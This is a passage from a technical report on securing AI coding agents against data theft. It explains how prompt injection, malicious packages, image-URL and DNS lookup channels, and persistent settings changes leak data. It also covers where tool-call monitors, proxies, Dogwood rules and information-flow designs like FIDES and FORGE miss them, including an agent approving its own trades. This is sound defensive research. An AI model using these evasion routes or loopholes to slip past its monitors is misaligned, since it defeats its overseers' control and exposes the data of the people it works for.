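Tool-call monitoring works best on this route because the agent has to propose the push or publication, and the monitor can check the contents before they are sent. Secret scanners already do this for credentials, many of which have a recognisable format. Prices look like any other numbers, so these scanners would miss them. A network proxy adds little because it can detect only encrypted traffic to an approved repository.

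### Permitted hosts and name lookups

An attacker can get past a list of permitted hosts by having an account or a readable log on one of them, as the Claude Cowork and Antigravity cases showed. The original Shai-Hulud worm put stolen credentials in public repositories that it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. A development team can hardly block GitHub, and the attacker could collect the data there without operating a server.

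Sometimes the request that sends data out comes from a program that displays the agent's text. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger disclosed that Cursor, a programming tool, could display diagrams containing images from any address. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists this among a month of similar findings. To display an image, the program first requests it from the given address, and an injected instruction can make the model write confidential data into that address. The server's owner can then read the data in the server's log. The agent writes the diagram without calling a network tool, so a monitor that checks only those calls would miss the request. A list of permitted hosts would block the request unless the attacker could read a permitted host's log.

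Malware can also redirect the agent's traffic. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports on npm packages that installed data-stealing programs on Windows and a backdoor on macOS, and also redirected AI agents' requests to services the attackers controlled. Requests to the model normally include the results of earlier tool calls, so if the agent has already read the price list, attackers who receive a later request get the prices without having to search for the file.

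Name lookups are a less obvious channel. Before a program connects to a host, it usually has to look up the host's numerical address. It sends the name to a local server called a resolver, which forwards unfamiliar names to the server responsible for the domain. If the attacker runs that server, any text placed in front of the domain name reaches the attacker with the lookup. The program does not need to connect to the attacker's machine, so a firewall that blocks only direct connections does not stop the leak.

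A host name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them carry 5 bits each, one DNS lookup carries 1,000 bits. A price list of 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits, would take 80 lookups. An access token of 40 random letters and digits has 40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238 bits and fits into one. With Ayush Paul's alphabet of links, which carries 4.7 bits per link, the token would take about 51 requests and the price list about 17,000. Limits on the number of requests therefore protect long documents much better than credentials.

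A proxy handles requests to permitted hosts, but there may be no grounds for blocking them. The best place to check DNS lookups is the resolver, which can log every name and refuse those outside an approved list. Unusually long names and many different names under one domain are warning signs. A tool-call monitor can detect this traffic only if the agent itself makes the request.

### Changes that act in a later session

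In the last route, the installation and the theft happen at different times. The attacker's code, or an agent acting on injected instructions, changes something that a later session will load, such as the agent's settings or memory, the editor's configuration, or the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine.

Suppose the engineer's agent installs a malicious package on Monday, in a session with no confidential data, and the package adds a command to the agent's settings. On Tuesday, the agent reads the price list in a new session, and the planted command runs and sends the prices out. A stateful rule that restricts the agent after it has both installed a package and read confidential data in one session would not apply on either day, because the two events happened in separate sessions.

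Trent reports that malware of the Shai-Hulud family adds a startup command to Claude Code's settings, or a task to the VS Code editor's settings, so that its code runs when a session starts or somebody opens a folder. Uninstalling the package may not help, because the altered settings are stored elsewhere. The skills that Zenity Labs found also stay on users' machines until someone removes them manually, even though Vercel and Microsoft have taken down the originals.

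In October 2026, a compromised version of the official Claude Code extension for VS Code added an SSH key, installed software that would keep running, and sent out details of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Version 2.1.314 then replaced it. If the machine accepts the attacker's key, the attacker can log in weeks later and copy files without involving the agent.

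An agent can also loosen its own security settings. Through another vulnerability on Willison's August 2025 list, an injected instruction could make the programming agent Amp edit its own settings file to permit new shell commands and connect new tools. Amp's developers have fixed this. A reference monitor has to be tamperproof, so it cannot rely on a policy stored in a file that the agent can edit.

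A tool-call monitor can block an agent's attempt to change its own settings through a tool call, but it can't detect changes made by package code. Those changes may cause no network traffic until the data is stolen, so detecting them requires an operating-system-level monitor or a comparison of the settings with a trusted copy before each session.

### Where each route is visible

An event counts as visible in this table if a monitor could observe it, even if the monitor could not identify it as harmful.

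| Route | Visible in a tool call | Visible on the network | Visible in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the package | Only the command that starts the code | The connection that carries the data out | The code's reading of files and credentials |
| Instructions in text | The actions the agent takes as a result | Only actions that use the network | File access by a script the agent runs |
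| A wrong package | The package's name | An ordinary download from the registry | A change in who owns the name |
| The agent's own output | The push or publication, including its contents if the monitor inspects them | Encrypted traffic to an approved host | Who will later read the published data |
| Permitted hosts and name lookups | Only requests the agent makes itself | Traffic that resembles normal use, and lookups if the resolver logs them | Who can read the data on the permitted host |
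| Changes that act later | Only changes the agent makes itself | Usually nothing until the data leaves | Changes made by package code |

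## What should a policy remember about a session, and how are its rules written?

A monitor can base its decisions only on events it has observed. In the price calculator example, it observes the agent's calls to read the price list (R), install the currency package (I) and push the code (P), but not what the package's own code does. The designer of a stateful policy chooses which observable events to store and in how much detail. If two sessions leave the same record and end in the same call, the policy has to treat them alike, even if only one is under attack.

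### State, event and decision

A designer can combine a stateful policy's decision and update steps in a single function:

(s, e) → (s′, d)

Here s is the stored state, e the new event, s′ the updated state and d the decision. Omnigent, which Databricks released in June 2026, uses this form directly. It wraps existing harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and intercepts their tool calls. Zaharia and colleagues explain that a developer writes the function and the Omnigent server stores its state between events. Events include tool calls, their results, and the model's input and output text. Besides allowing, denying or asking, a policy can change a message before passing it on.

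The npm rule from Zaharia and colleagues, which requires a person's approval for a push after the agent has downloaded a new package, needs only one bit of state. In its simplest version the bit starts at 0 and nothing resets it:

| State before | Event | State after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Push | 0 | Allow |
| 0 | npm download | 1 | Allow |
| 1 | npm download | 1 | Allow |
| 1 | Push | 1 | Ask |

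Each Omnigent policy has its own variables, which other policies cannot read, so a policy with a rule that depends on both R and I has to record both. When several policies apply to the same call, a single denial blocks it. The agent has a tool for adding policies, but Sinha and Zaharia note that a user must approve each addition and that no tool removes or edits a policy. An injected instruction therefore cannot cancel a rule by adding a more permissive one.

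*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the security automaton, a state machine that follows a program step by step and halts it when the current state has no transition for the next step. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad event never happens. "No push after R and I" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite step, which the monitor can block. A monitor can't enforce "the agent eventually deletes its working copy of the price list", because the agent could always still delete the copy later. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no push until the agent has deleted the copy".

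### Flags

A flag records that something has happened, but not when or how often. *Innocent until combined* (Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja) uses two flags to guard against Willison's lethal trifecta. One records that the agent has read private data, and the other that it has taken in untrusted content. The third part of the trifecta, sending data out, needs no flag because it is the action the policy checks. The policy denies an outbound call if both flags are set, and allows everything else.

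The demonstration uses a customer-support agent that can read internal documents and support tickets and send email. One ticket contains a fake account-handling note that tells the agent to look up the quarter's revenue and email a copy to an outside mailbox. Without the policy, the agent sends the figures. With the policy, reading the ticket sets the untrusted flag and reading the revenue document sets the private flag, so the policy denies the email. In another run, a customer asks for a new password-reset link. The agent reads no private data, so the policy allows its reply.

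A person assigns tools to flags in the agent's configuration, and the agent cannot change these assignments. Otherwise an injected instruction could make it reclassify the revenue document as public. The policy can also inspect the details of a call, for instance to treat external web addresses as untrusted and internal ones as safe. A flag changes only if the agent receives data, so a search that finds no document does not set it. Instructions from another agent count as untrusted content, so a sub-agent cannot send anything out once it has read private data.

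The policy may block legitimate replies, although Sinha and colleagues present it as free of false positives. A password reset is an easy case, but a customer who asks about a late delivery needs an answer from the company's order records. If those records count as private, the customer's ticket sets both flags and the agent cannot reply. Support agents probably handle many such tickets. The flags record which kinds of data the agent has read, not what is in the email.

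In the price-list example, R would set the private flag and I would set the untrusted flag, so the policy would deny P. The test for I would have to be written carefully, because programming agents usually install packages through a general command-line tool, so the policy has to recognise an install command in the text of the call.

*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) proposed similar rules for downloaded programs. The system would keep a selective record of a program's earlier requests and use that record to judge the next one. One policy in the paper let an unknown program act as a browser, an editor or a command shell. The program's early requests determined which of the three it was, and it then lost the permissions that only the other two needed.

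### Sets

A set records which items the agent has dealt with. In Omnigent's Google Drive policy, it contains the documents the agent has created during the session. By default, the agent may edit only those documents. A fixed list of permitted documents could not include them, because they do not exist when someone writes the list.

An administrator can also mark documents as confidential. Once the agent opens one of them, it may write only to documents with that mark, so it can no longer edit an unmarked draft, even one it created earlier in the session. This keeps confidential text out of less protected files, as in the Bell-LaPadula model of military security. The policy covers only Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, so it would not stop the agent from typing prices into a source file on the engineer's disk.

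*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), by David Brewer and Michael Nash, describes a policy for consultants who advise competing companies, which tracks the set of files each consultant has read. At first, a consultant may read any client's files. After reading one bank's files, the consultant may no longer read a rival bank's, but may still read an oil company's. Because permissions depend on what each consultant reads first, nobody can list them in advance.

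### Running totals

A policy can keep a running total, such as money spent or points for risky actions. In Omnigent's risk-score policy, an administrator decides how many points each action adds and which actions are restricted once the total reaches a limit. A routine call might add one or two points, while reading a highly confidential document might add many more.

Sinha and Zaharia demonstrated the policy on the vendor-review agent with the tampered checklist. Each call to the document-reading tool adds 30 points to a score, and once the score reaches 50, the policy denies calls to the email tool.

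| Step | Score afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the checklist with the injected instruction | 0 | Allow |
| Open one vendor document | 30 | Allow |
| Open another vendor document | 60 | Allow |
| Email the summary | 60 | Deny |

The policy stops this attack but can fail if the scenario changes slightly. If all the confidential pricing terms are in one document, the agent needs to open only that one. The score is then only 30, so the email to the attacker goes out. The injected text adds no points because the agent fetches the checklist with a different tool.

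The policy also blocks the legitimate report, which the agent is meant to send. With an untampered checklist, the agent opens the same two documents and reaches 60 points, so the policy denies its email to the company's reviewers. Sinha and Zaharia suggest having the policy ask a person instead of denying the call. Every routine review would then wait for approval, and the person would have to notice the wrong address when a checklist had been tampered with.

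Changing the point values cannot solve this, because both sessions contain the same reads and therefore always have the same score when the agent proposes the email. If reading a confidential document adds 50 points, a single read is enough to block the email, but the honest review is still blocked. The sessions differ in the recipient, so a limit on recipients would distinguish them, even though Sinha and Zaharia write that no rule about a single action could have caught the attack. The score is more useful when the recipient is legitimate but the amount of data is suspicious.

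A score also cannot express a combination exactly. If R and I each add 30 points and the limit is 50, the policy blocks a push after R and I, as intended, but it also blocks a push after two installations in a session that never read the price list. If each installation adds only 5 points, ten installations still reach the limit, and if each adds 0, installations have no effect. Two flags, one for R and one for I, express the combination exactly, because the policy can block a push when both are set.

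Running totals suit rules about quantity. Omnigent's cost policy can pause the agent after every $100 it spends on model calls and ask whether to continue. At a hard limit, it blocks the expensive model until the agent switches to a cheaper one. A company can also set a daily limit for each user, which counts spending across sessions. Keeping records across sessions could also help when a malicious package arrives in one session and steals data in a later one. If the monitor kept a flag for the machine as well as the session, it could ask a person before the agent opened the list on a machine with a new package.

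These demonstrations come from Databricks, which makes Omnigent. Each uses a staged attack, and only the trifecta demonstration includes a harmless run. They show that the software works as designed, but don't measure how many attacks it would stop or how much legitimate work it would interrupt. Omnigent's open-source version is in alpha. Databricks says the managed version is in beta and supports only the built-in policies, so a company that wants its own flags for R and I has to run the open-source version.

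### Ordered history

Flags, sets and totals leave out the order and timing of events unless the developer adds them. Some rules need that information, such as a rule that an approval is valid for an hour or for a single payment. An Omnigent developer could store a list of past events and write code to search it. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, instead designed Dogwood, a language for such rules, and released it as open source in August 2026. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, enforces Dogwood rules at a gateway, a server that the agent's tool calls pass through.

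Dogwood extends an older AWS language called Cedar, which evaluates one request at a time. In both languages, policy authors write `permit` and `forbid` rules about a principal (who makes the request), an action and a resource (what the action applies to). The gateway allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block, whose conditions refer to earlier events in the session.

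AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes three kinds of event. A `request` event means the gateway authorised a call. A `response` event means the tool finished successfully, and it includes the tool's output. An `error` event means the gateway denied the call or the tool failed. Policy writers have to choose between these carefully because, for example, a spending limit that counts only completed payments can fail when an agent makes several payments in parallel.

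The two main operators search the history for a matching event. Let t₀ ≤ t₁ ≤ … ≤ tₙ be the times of the events in a session, where event n is the call under review.

- "`formerly within` w, A" is true if some event j ≤ n matches A and tₙ − tⱼ ≤ w.
- "B `since within` w, A" is true if some event j ≤ n matches A, tₙ − tⱼ ≤ w, and B is true at every event after j, up to and including n.

A one-time approval shows how `since within` works. The rule permits a payment if the latest approval is at most an hour old and no payment has finished since then. Suppose a person approves at 9:00 and the agent requests a payment at 9:05. No payment has finished since 9:00, so the gateway permits it. By the time the agent requests another at 9:10, the first payment has finished, so the condition is false and the gateway refuses. A new approval at 9:20 makes the condition true again.

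The history that a policy checks includes the call under review. If a rule forbids a payment within a minute of the last payment request, each new request matches itself and the gateway blocks every payment. AWS avoids this by writing the rule with `response`, which the current call doesn't match because it hasn't finished.

Dogwood can also count events and add up their values. One AWS example forbids a transfer if the five-minute total, including the current request, is 3,000 or more. If the agent requests three transfers of 1,000 within five minutes, the gateway allows the first two and refuses the third. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not people, so a rule requiring two approvals could accept both from the same person.

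InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that the operators are shorthand for formulas in a part of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a formula can refer to other moments in the history, "metric" that it can specify how far away they are, and "first-order" that it can use variables for data such as account numbers. A rule can therefore permit a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned earlier in the session. This gives Dogwood the equivalent of a set, since the history contains every account number the lookups returned.

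AWS's *Temporal policies* lists limits of 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and 24 hours per time window. The 24-hour limit means that if an agent reads the price list at 9:00 on Monday and pushes code at 10:00 on Tuesday, no temporal condition can match the read, although the prices may still be in the model's input. By contrast, an Omnigent flag stays set until the session ends.

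### Mistakes in written rules

Dogwood rules are short, but they can still be wrong. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* develops seven policies for a private-banking agent, and several of the printed rules differ from their descriptions. One policy is supposed to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the human advisor. The printed rule permits trading *unless* the advisor has interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes, so the agent can trade only when the advisor has been away.

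Another rule is meant to limit the agent to trading in a portfolio that an earlier lookup returned. But its condition compares only the client's profile number with the one in the lookup and never checks the portfolio, so an agent could look up the right client and then trade in somebody else's portfolio.

Combining the permits also weakens their limits. One permits a trade if the session's total is below $60,000, and another permits any trade below $25,000, or a larger one with approval. A single matching `permit` is enough, so a $15,000 trade would go through even after the session had passed $60,000. To enforce both limits, the author could put them in one `permit` or write each as a `forbid`. The quota of three operators makes a single `permit` impractical for long lists of conditions, so restrictions are usually better written as separate `forbid` rules.

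The approval rule in the same post checks for a call to an approval tool whose *input* contains the word "approved". The agent chooses the input to its own calls, so if it can use the approval tool, it can approve its own trades. An example in the AWS documentation checks the tool's *output* instead, which is safer if the output comes from a person.

### The loss of automated analysis

Software can check Cedar policies for some of these mistakes. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source toolkit for verifying how a set of policies behaves. For Cedar, an automated procedure can determine whether a new version of a policy allows any request that the old version refused. The answer covers every possible request, which testing examples cannot do.

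Temporal conditions do not support this analysis, which is AWS's stated reason for creating a separate language, according to InfoQ. A tool would have to compare the policies for every possible history of events, not just every request. No general procedure can decide whether two formulas in the full logic always agree.

NVIDIA has been more cautious. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison of policies as a reason for choosing Cedar for OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, and treats temporal policies as a later step. This order makes sense for a product whose permissions change often, because an administrator can check whether each change allows anything new. For now, it leaves out rules such as "no push after R and I".

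People who write temporal rules have to rely more on testing. AgentCore has a log-only mode, which records what a policy would have decided without blocking anything. This mode would soon reveal the error in the inverted trading rule, but it only tests histories that actually occur. If a rule has only a few flags, its writer can check every possible case by hand. Two flags have four possible states, so with three kinds of event there are only 4 × 3 = 12 cases.

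The open-source interpreter is also meant for experiments, not production. A company that builds its own enforcement needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep customers' histories separate. The history may contain confidential data because it records the inputs and outputs of tool calls.

### A rule for the price list

The following rules are an untested illustration in Dogwood's style, with invented action names.

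```
permit (
    principal,
    action in [Action::"read_prices",
               Action::"install_package",
               Action::"push_code"],
    resource
);

// Push rule
forbid (principal, action == Action::"push_code", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
        Action::"read_prices"::request{ eventResource: resource }
    && formerly within 24h
        Action::"install_package"::request{ eventResource: resource }
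};

// Install rule
forbid (principal, action == Action::"install_package", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
        Action::"read_prices"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The `permit` allows all three actions by default. The push rule blocks P if both R and I have happened, in either order. The install rule blocks I if R has happened.

Both rules match `request` events. If the push rule matched `response` events instead, it would miss an installation that failed halfway, even though the package's install script may already have run. AgentCore would record that failure as an `error`, but the history contains the authorised request whether the installation succeeds or fails.

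Dogwood has no "ask" decision, so an approval has to be an event in the history. The push rule could make an exception if a person has approved a push in the last ten minutes and no push has finished since. That condition needs a `since within`, which brings the rule to three temporal operators, the most AgentCore allows.

The rules also have to run where the agent acts. AgentCore's gateway checks only calls that pass through it, so it normally misses `npm install` and `git push` when an agent on the engineer's laptop runs them as local commands. AWS has since released Strands Box for this case, an open-source sandbox that uses Dogwood. Zorz (2026) reports in *Strands Box* that the sandbox checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands or code or call an API.

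### The six orders of reading, installing and pushing

If R, I and P each happen once, they can occur in six orders. The table shows which action the rules block in each order.

| Order | Push rule alone | Push rule and install rule |
|---|---|---|
| R, I, P | P | I |
| I, R, P | P | P |
| R, P, I | None | I |
| P, R, I | None | I |
| I, P, R | None | None |
| P, I, R | None | None |

The push rule takes effect in two orders, because only those two end with P. Adding the install rule brings the total to four and also improves the result for R, I, P by stopping the agent before the package's code reaches a machine that holds the price list.

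A sequence of actions can leak confidential data even when the monitor blocks one of them. In R, P, I (read, push, install), the push happens before the install rule refuses the package, so if the agent has typed the real prices into the source code, they are already in the shared repository. R, I, P can leak them too, even with both rules in force. The gateway refuses I, so the history contains no authorised installation, and the push rule then allows P.

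To cover the agent's own mistakes, the push rule would have to apply after R even if the agent has installed nothing. The two rules would still intervene in the same four orders, but they would now stop the push in R, P, I. Every push after R would need approval, including the good one.

The install rule also restricts how the engineer can work. The agent may discover only after reading the price list that it contains several currencies and that a currency package would help. By then the rule forbids the installation, so the engineer has to anticipate the need and have the agent install the package before it reads the list. The job then runs in the order I, R, P, and a person approves the push at the end.

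The orders I, P, R and P, I, R trigger no rule. The push is harmless in both because the agent has not yet read the price list. But the package is already installed when the agent opens the list, and its code may still be running in the background or may run again at the next test. These two orders are safe only if the installed code can no longer run when the list arrives, or cannot read it. The same condition applies to I, R, P, where the person approves the push but has no control over what the package does after R.

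A third rule could forbid R after I. Together with the install rule, it would make reading and installing mutually exclusive, much as the Chinese Wall policy does for access to two rival banks' data. All six orders contain both R and I, so the monitor would block them all, and the engineer could not finish the job in one session. To let the agent do both, the policy would need some way to keep the package from accessing the prices other than restricting the order of tool calls.

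## Can a policy follow the data instead of the order of events?

A rule about the order of tool calls treats every push after R (reading the price list) and I (installing the package) the same, whatever the push contains. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data by how secret it is and how far its source is trusted. Anything derived from the data inherits those labels, and a monitor checks them before each outgoing call. The method loses precision in an agent because nobody can tell which parts of the input the language model used. Much of the research tries to recover that precision.

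### Labels for secrecy and trust

A secrecy label can be a level, such as "public" or "secret", or a list of the people who may read the data. A trust label, which computer scientists call an integrity label, is usually just "trusted" or "untrusted". If the agent derives z from x and y, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ stands for a join. Secret joined with public gives secret, and untrusted joined with trusted gives untrusted. The join of two lists of readers is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

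Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to know the figures yet, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the monitor blocks an automatic reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

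### No read up, no write down

The best-known rules of this kind come from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who formalised the US military's handling of classified documents in the early 1970s. Their model gives every document a level and every user a clearance. Users may not read documents above their clearance ("no read up") or write to a place below it ("no write down"). The second rule applies even to honest users, because a program running on their behalf might copy secrets into a less protected file.

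If the price list has a higher level than the shared repository, an agent cleared to read the list can never push to the repository. With fixed clearances, this holds even before the agent has read anything, so P (the push) fails in all six orders of R, I and P. A variant called the high-water mark starts the agent at a low level and raises that level each time the agent opens a more secret document, so the agent can push before R. Omnigent's document policy works in much the same way.

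Neither version accounts for whether the package is trustworthy. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model covers trust by reversing the two rules, so a user may not read less trusted data or write to more trusted places. Under Biba's rules, an agent that must keep its trusted status could not read a stranger's documentation.

### Labelling the price list

Suppose that "staff" means the people who may read the price list, and that the outside contractors who can read the repository are not staff. Strangers wrote the package, so its documentation and the installer's messages are untrusted, though not secret.

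| Step | What enters the model's input | Label of the new data | Label of the whole input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer's instructions | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| R | The price list | Trusted, staff only | Trusted, staff only |
| I | Installer messages and documentation | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, staff only |

The agent now proposes call P. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions that a monitor can check. The first is that the call comes from a trusted context, meaning that no untrusted data could have influenced it. The second is that everyone who will receive the data is on the data's list of permitted readers. A policy can require both conditions or accept either one. The argument for accepting either is that an attacker cannot have caused a release decided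 in a trusted context, so the monitor can treat it as intended.

| What the agent has done before P | Policy that accepts either condition | Policy that requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither R nor I | Allow | Allow |
| R only | Allow | Block |
| I only | Allow | Block |
| R and I | Block | Block |

The middle column matches the earlier push rule, which blocked a push only after both R and I. When the model's whole input is labeled as one unit, the two labels work like two flags. The middle column also has the same gap as that rule, because it allows a push after R alone, even if the push contains real prices. The stricter policy closes this gap by blocking nearly everything.

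Labels do have two advantages over flags. If the company removes the contractors from the repository, only staff can read it, so the same push becomes acceptable without a rule change. Labels can also outlast a session. In Costa and colleagues' model, whatever a tool writes to storage takes on the labels of the call, so a working copy of the prices saved on Monday would still be "staff only" when another session opened it on Tuesday.

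This scheme does not cover the package's own code. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's tools are trustworthy and that only the data may be hostile, but a package is hostile data that a trusted command-line tool then runs.

### Over-labelling

The engineer's good push contains a formula and no prices, yet it gets the same label as a push of the whole list. The model had the prices in its input when it wrote the formula, and the monitor must assume that any part of the input may have influenced the output. Each new document can only make the label more restrictive, so eventually the agent can hardly send anything to anyone.

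This problem is older than language models. Under the high-water mark policy Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, an unclassified dictionary became secret once someone writing a secret report looked up a word in it.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. Without attacks, a plain GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. With labels and policy checks, it completed 37.5% and 20%. The completion rate for travel tasks hardly fell, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaked.

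One remedy is to identify which messages influenced an answer and have the model generate it again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only their labels. Costa and colleagues mention this approach but chose to keep data with restrictive labels out of the model's input.

### FIDES

FIDES, the design in Costa and colleagues' paper, builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern. When a tool returns data that would make the label of the model's input more restrictive, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the harness fills in the contents when it calls that tool. For example, the model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, so instructions hidden in the emails can't affect who receives them.

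To summarise the emails, the main model calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. Its output goes into another variable. An injected instruction may still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it cannot start a tool call.

Some tasks depend on what the data contains. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting, so the main model needs this information. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and records this limit as part of the label. The policy can then accept the answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

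The same technique could suit the price calculator. The main model could leave the price list in a variable and receive only two answers about it: whether it contains more than one currency (1 bit) and which of four discount schemes it uses (2 bits). It could then write the code from those answers, test it with invented prices and push it, and would have received at most three bits of information about the list. This use is untested. Costa and colleagues' experiments hid only untrusted data, relied on policy checks for confidential data, and did not include restricted answers.

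With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every planted attack from achieving a result that the policy forbade, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the plain agent without checks. When FIDES hid data but ran no checks, 21 attacks still succeeded, because the model could choose to open a variable holding hidden data and then obey what it found there.

FIDES recovered only part of the task completion lost to the checks. On average across the four groups of tasks, the plain agent completed about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some failures were mistakes, such as confusing variable names, while others happened because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions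 in it, which the policy forbids.

The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions. If the agent installs a currency package only when the price list has several currencies, anyone who can see the installation learns that the list has several currencies without seeing a price. Preventing such inferences would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

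### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's documentation describes it as available only in Python and gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but this marks its context as private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data.

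By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables. A developer can turn this off and rely on the policy checks. One untrusted bug report then makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it from the context. The documentation lists this as a current limitation. The framework also has a trial mode that propagates labels without blocking anything.

Unlabelled tools default to "untrusted, public". This default is secure for trust but not for confidentiality, although Microsoft calls it secure by default. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads the price list, the prices enter the context as public data. Only a tool that refuses to run in untrusted contexts would then keep them from being sent out, because a confidentiality limit lets public data through.

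Microsoft and GitHub have also built experimental label support into GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line programming agent. This support covers selected tools from GitHub's own server, so it would not label a price list on the engineer's disk. A separate Microsoft prototype uses labels to improve approval requests. Before the agent posts to a Teams channel, the policy looks up the channel's members and tells the user which of them would gain access to data they aren't already allowed to read. A similar warning that a push would reveal the price list to two contractors would help the engineer far more than seeing only `git push origin main`.

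### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from data more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that a planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. This seriously restricts programming agents, which usually have to read an error message before they know what to do next. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance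 where data will flow.

### FORGE's event graph

Unlike FIDES and CaMeL, which change how the agent works, FORGE adds a monitor outside the agent's reasoning loop without changing the loop. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), who present FORGE in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, designed it to record what may have influenced each action, which they call the action's provenance.

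FORGE stores a session as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's output depends on every message in the history it received. FORGE deliberately includes edges that may be unnecessary, even though they may cause unnecessary refusals, because a missing edge would hide an influence from the policy.

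Policies are in Datalog, a logical language that began as a way to query databases. In a Datalog rule, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Adapted to the price list, Palumbo and colleagues' main example looks like this:

```
Untrusted(x) :- PackageText(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Secret(x) :- PriceList(x).
Secret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).

Deny(p) :- Push(p), Untrusted(p), Secret(p).
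```

The first line marks text from the package as untrusted. The second recursively marks any event that depends on an untrusted event. If the agent reads the package's documentation, writes a summary and later bases a push on the summary, the rule marks the summary and then the push. The next two lines do the same for secrecy, and the last line denies a push that carries both marks.

Before an action runs, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything the action depends on, then evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission. Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, and the median check took less than a millisecond in one of the tests. If FORGE denies the action, it returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try a permitted alternative.

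For a single agent with one long conversation, these rules again block the same pushes as two session-wide flags, because each call depends on the whole history. The graph helps when several agents divide the work. Suppose one agent reads the price list and writes the calculator while another tries currency packages in a separate conversation. The flags would block the first agent's push as soon as the second installed a package. In FORGE's graph, that push becomes untrusted only if a message or file from the second agent reaches the first.

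A policy can also use the graph to require checks on the agent's work. In a demonstration with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked `git push` until security scanners had passed every recent edit. A scan counted only if it depended on the edit, so the agent could not satisfy the rule by scanning the code first and changing it afterwards. The agent had written a database query that an attacker could manipulate. Because FORGE blocked the push, the agent ran the scanner, which found the flaw, and fixed the code before pushing. A company could require a scan for prices in the same way, although the scanner would have to recognise prices in altered forms.

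Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run if two conditions hold. The first, complete mediation, is that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect. The second, faithful observation, is that the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. Malicious package code can break both conditions because it can act without making any call that FORGE intercepts. The guarantee also does not ensure that the policy is a good one.

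### FORGE's tests

Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE on an agent with access to classified files and email, using GPT-4.1-mini. In each of five trials, the agent had to summarise an outside company's document containing a fake compliance order to email top-secret merger plans to an external address. It also had to complete a harmless task, sending a colleague a summary of a quarterly report. A prompt forbidding the agent to leak data failed in all five trials. Three versions of FORGE's policies, two based on Bell-LaPadula and one on the combination of untrusted and secret data, stopped the leak every time, and the agent always completed the harmless task. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

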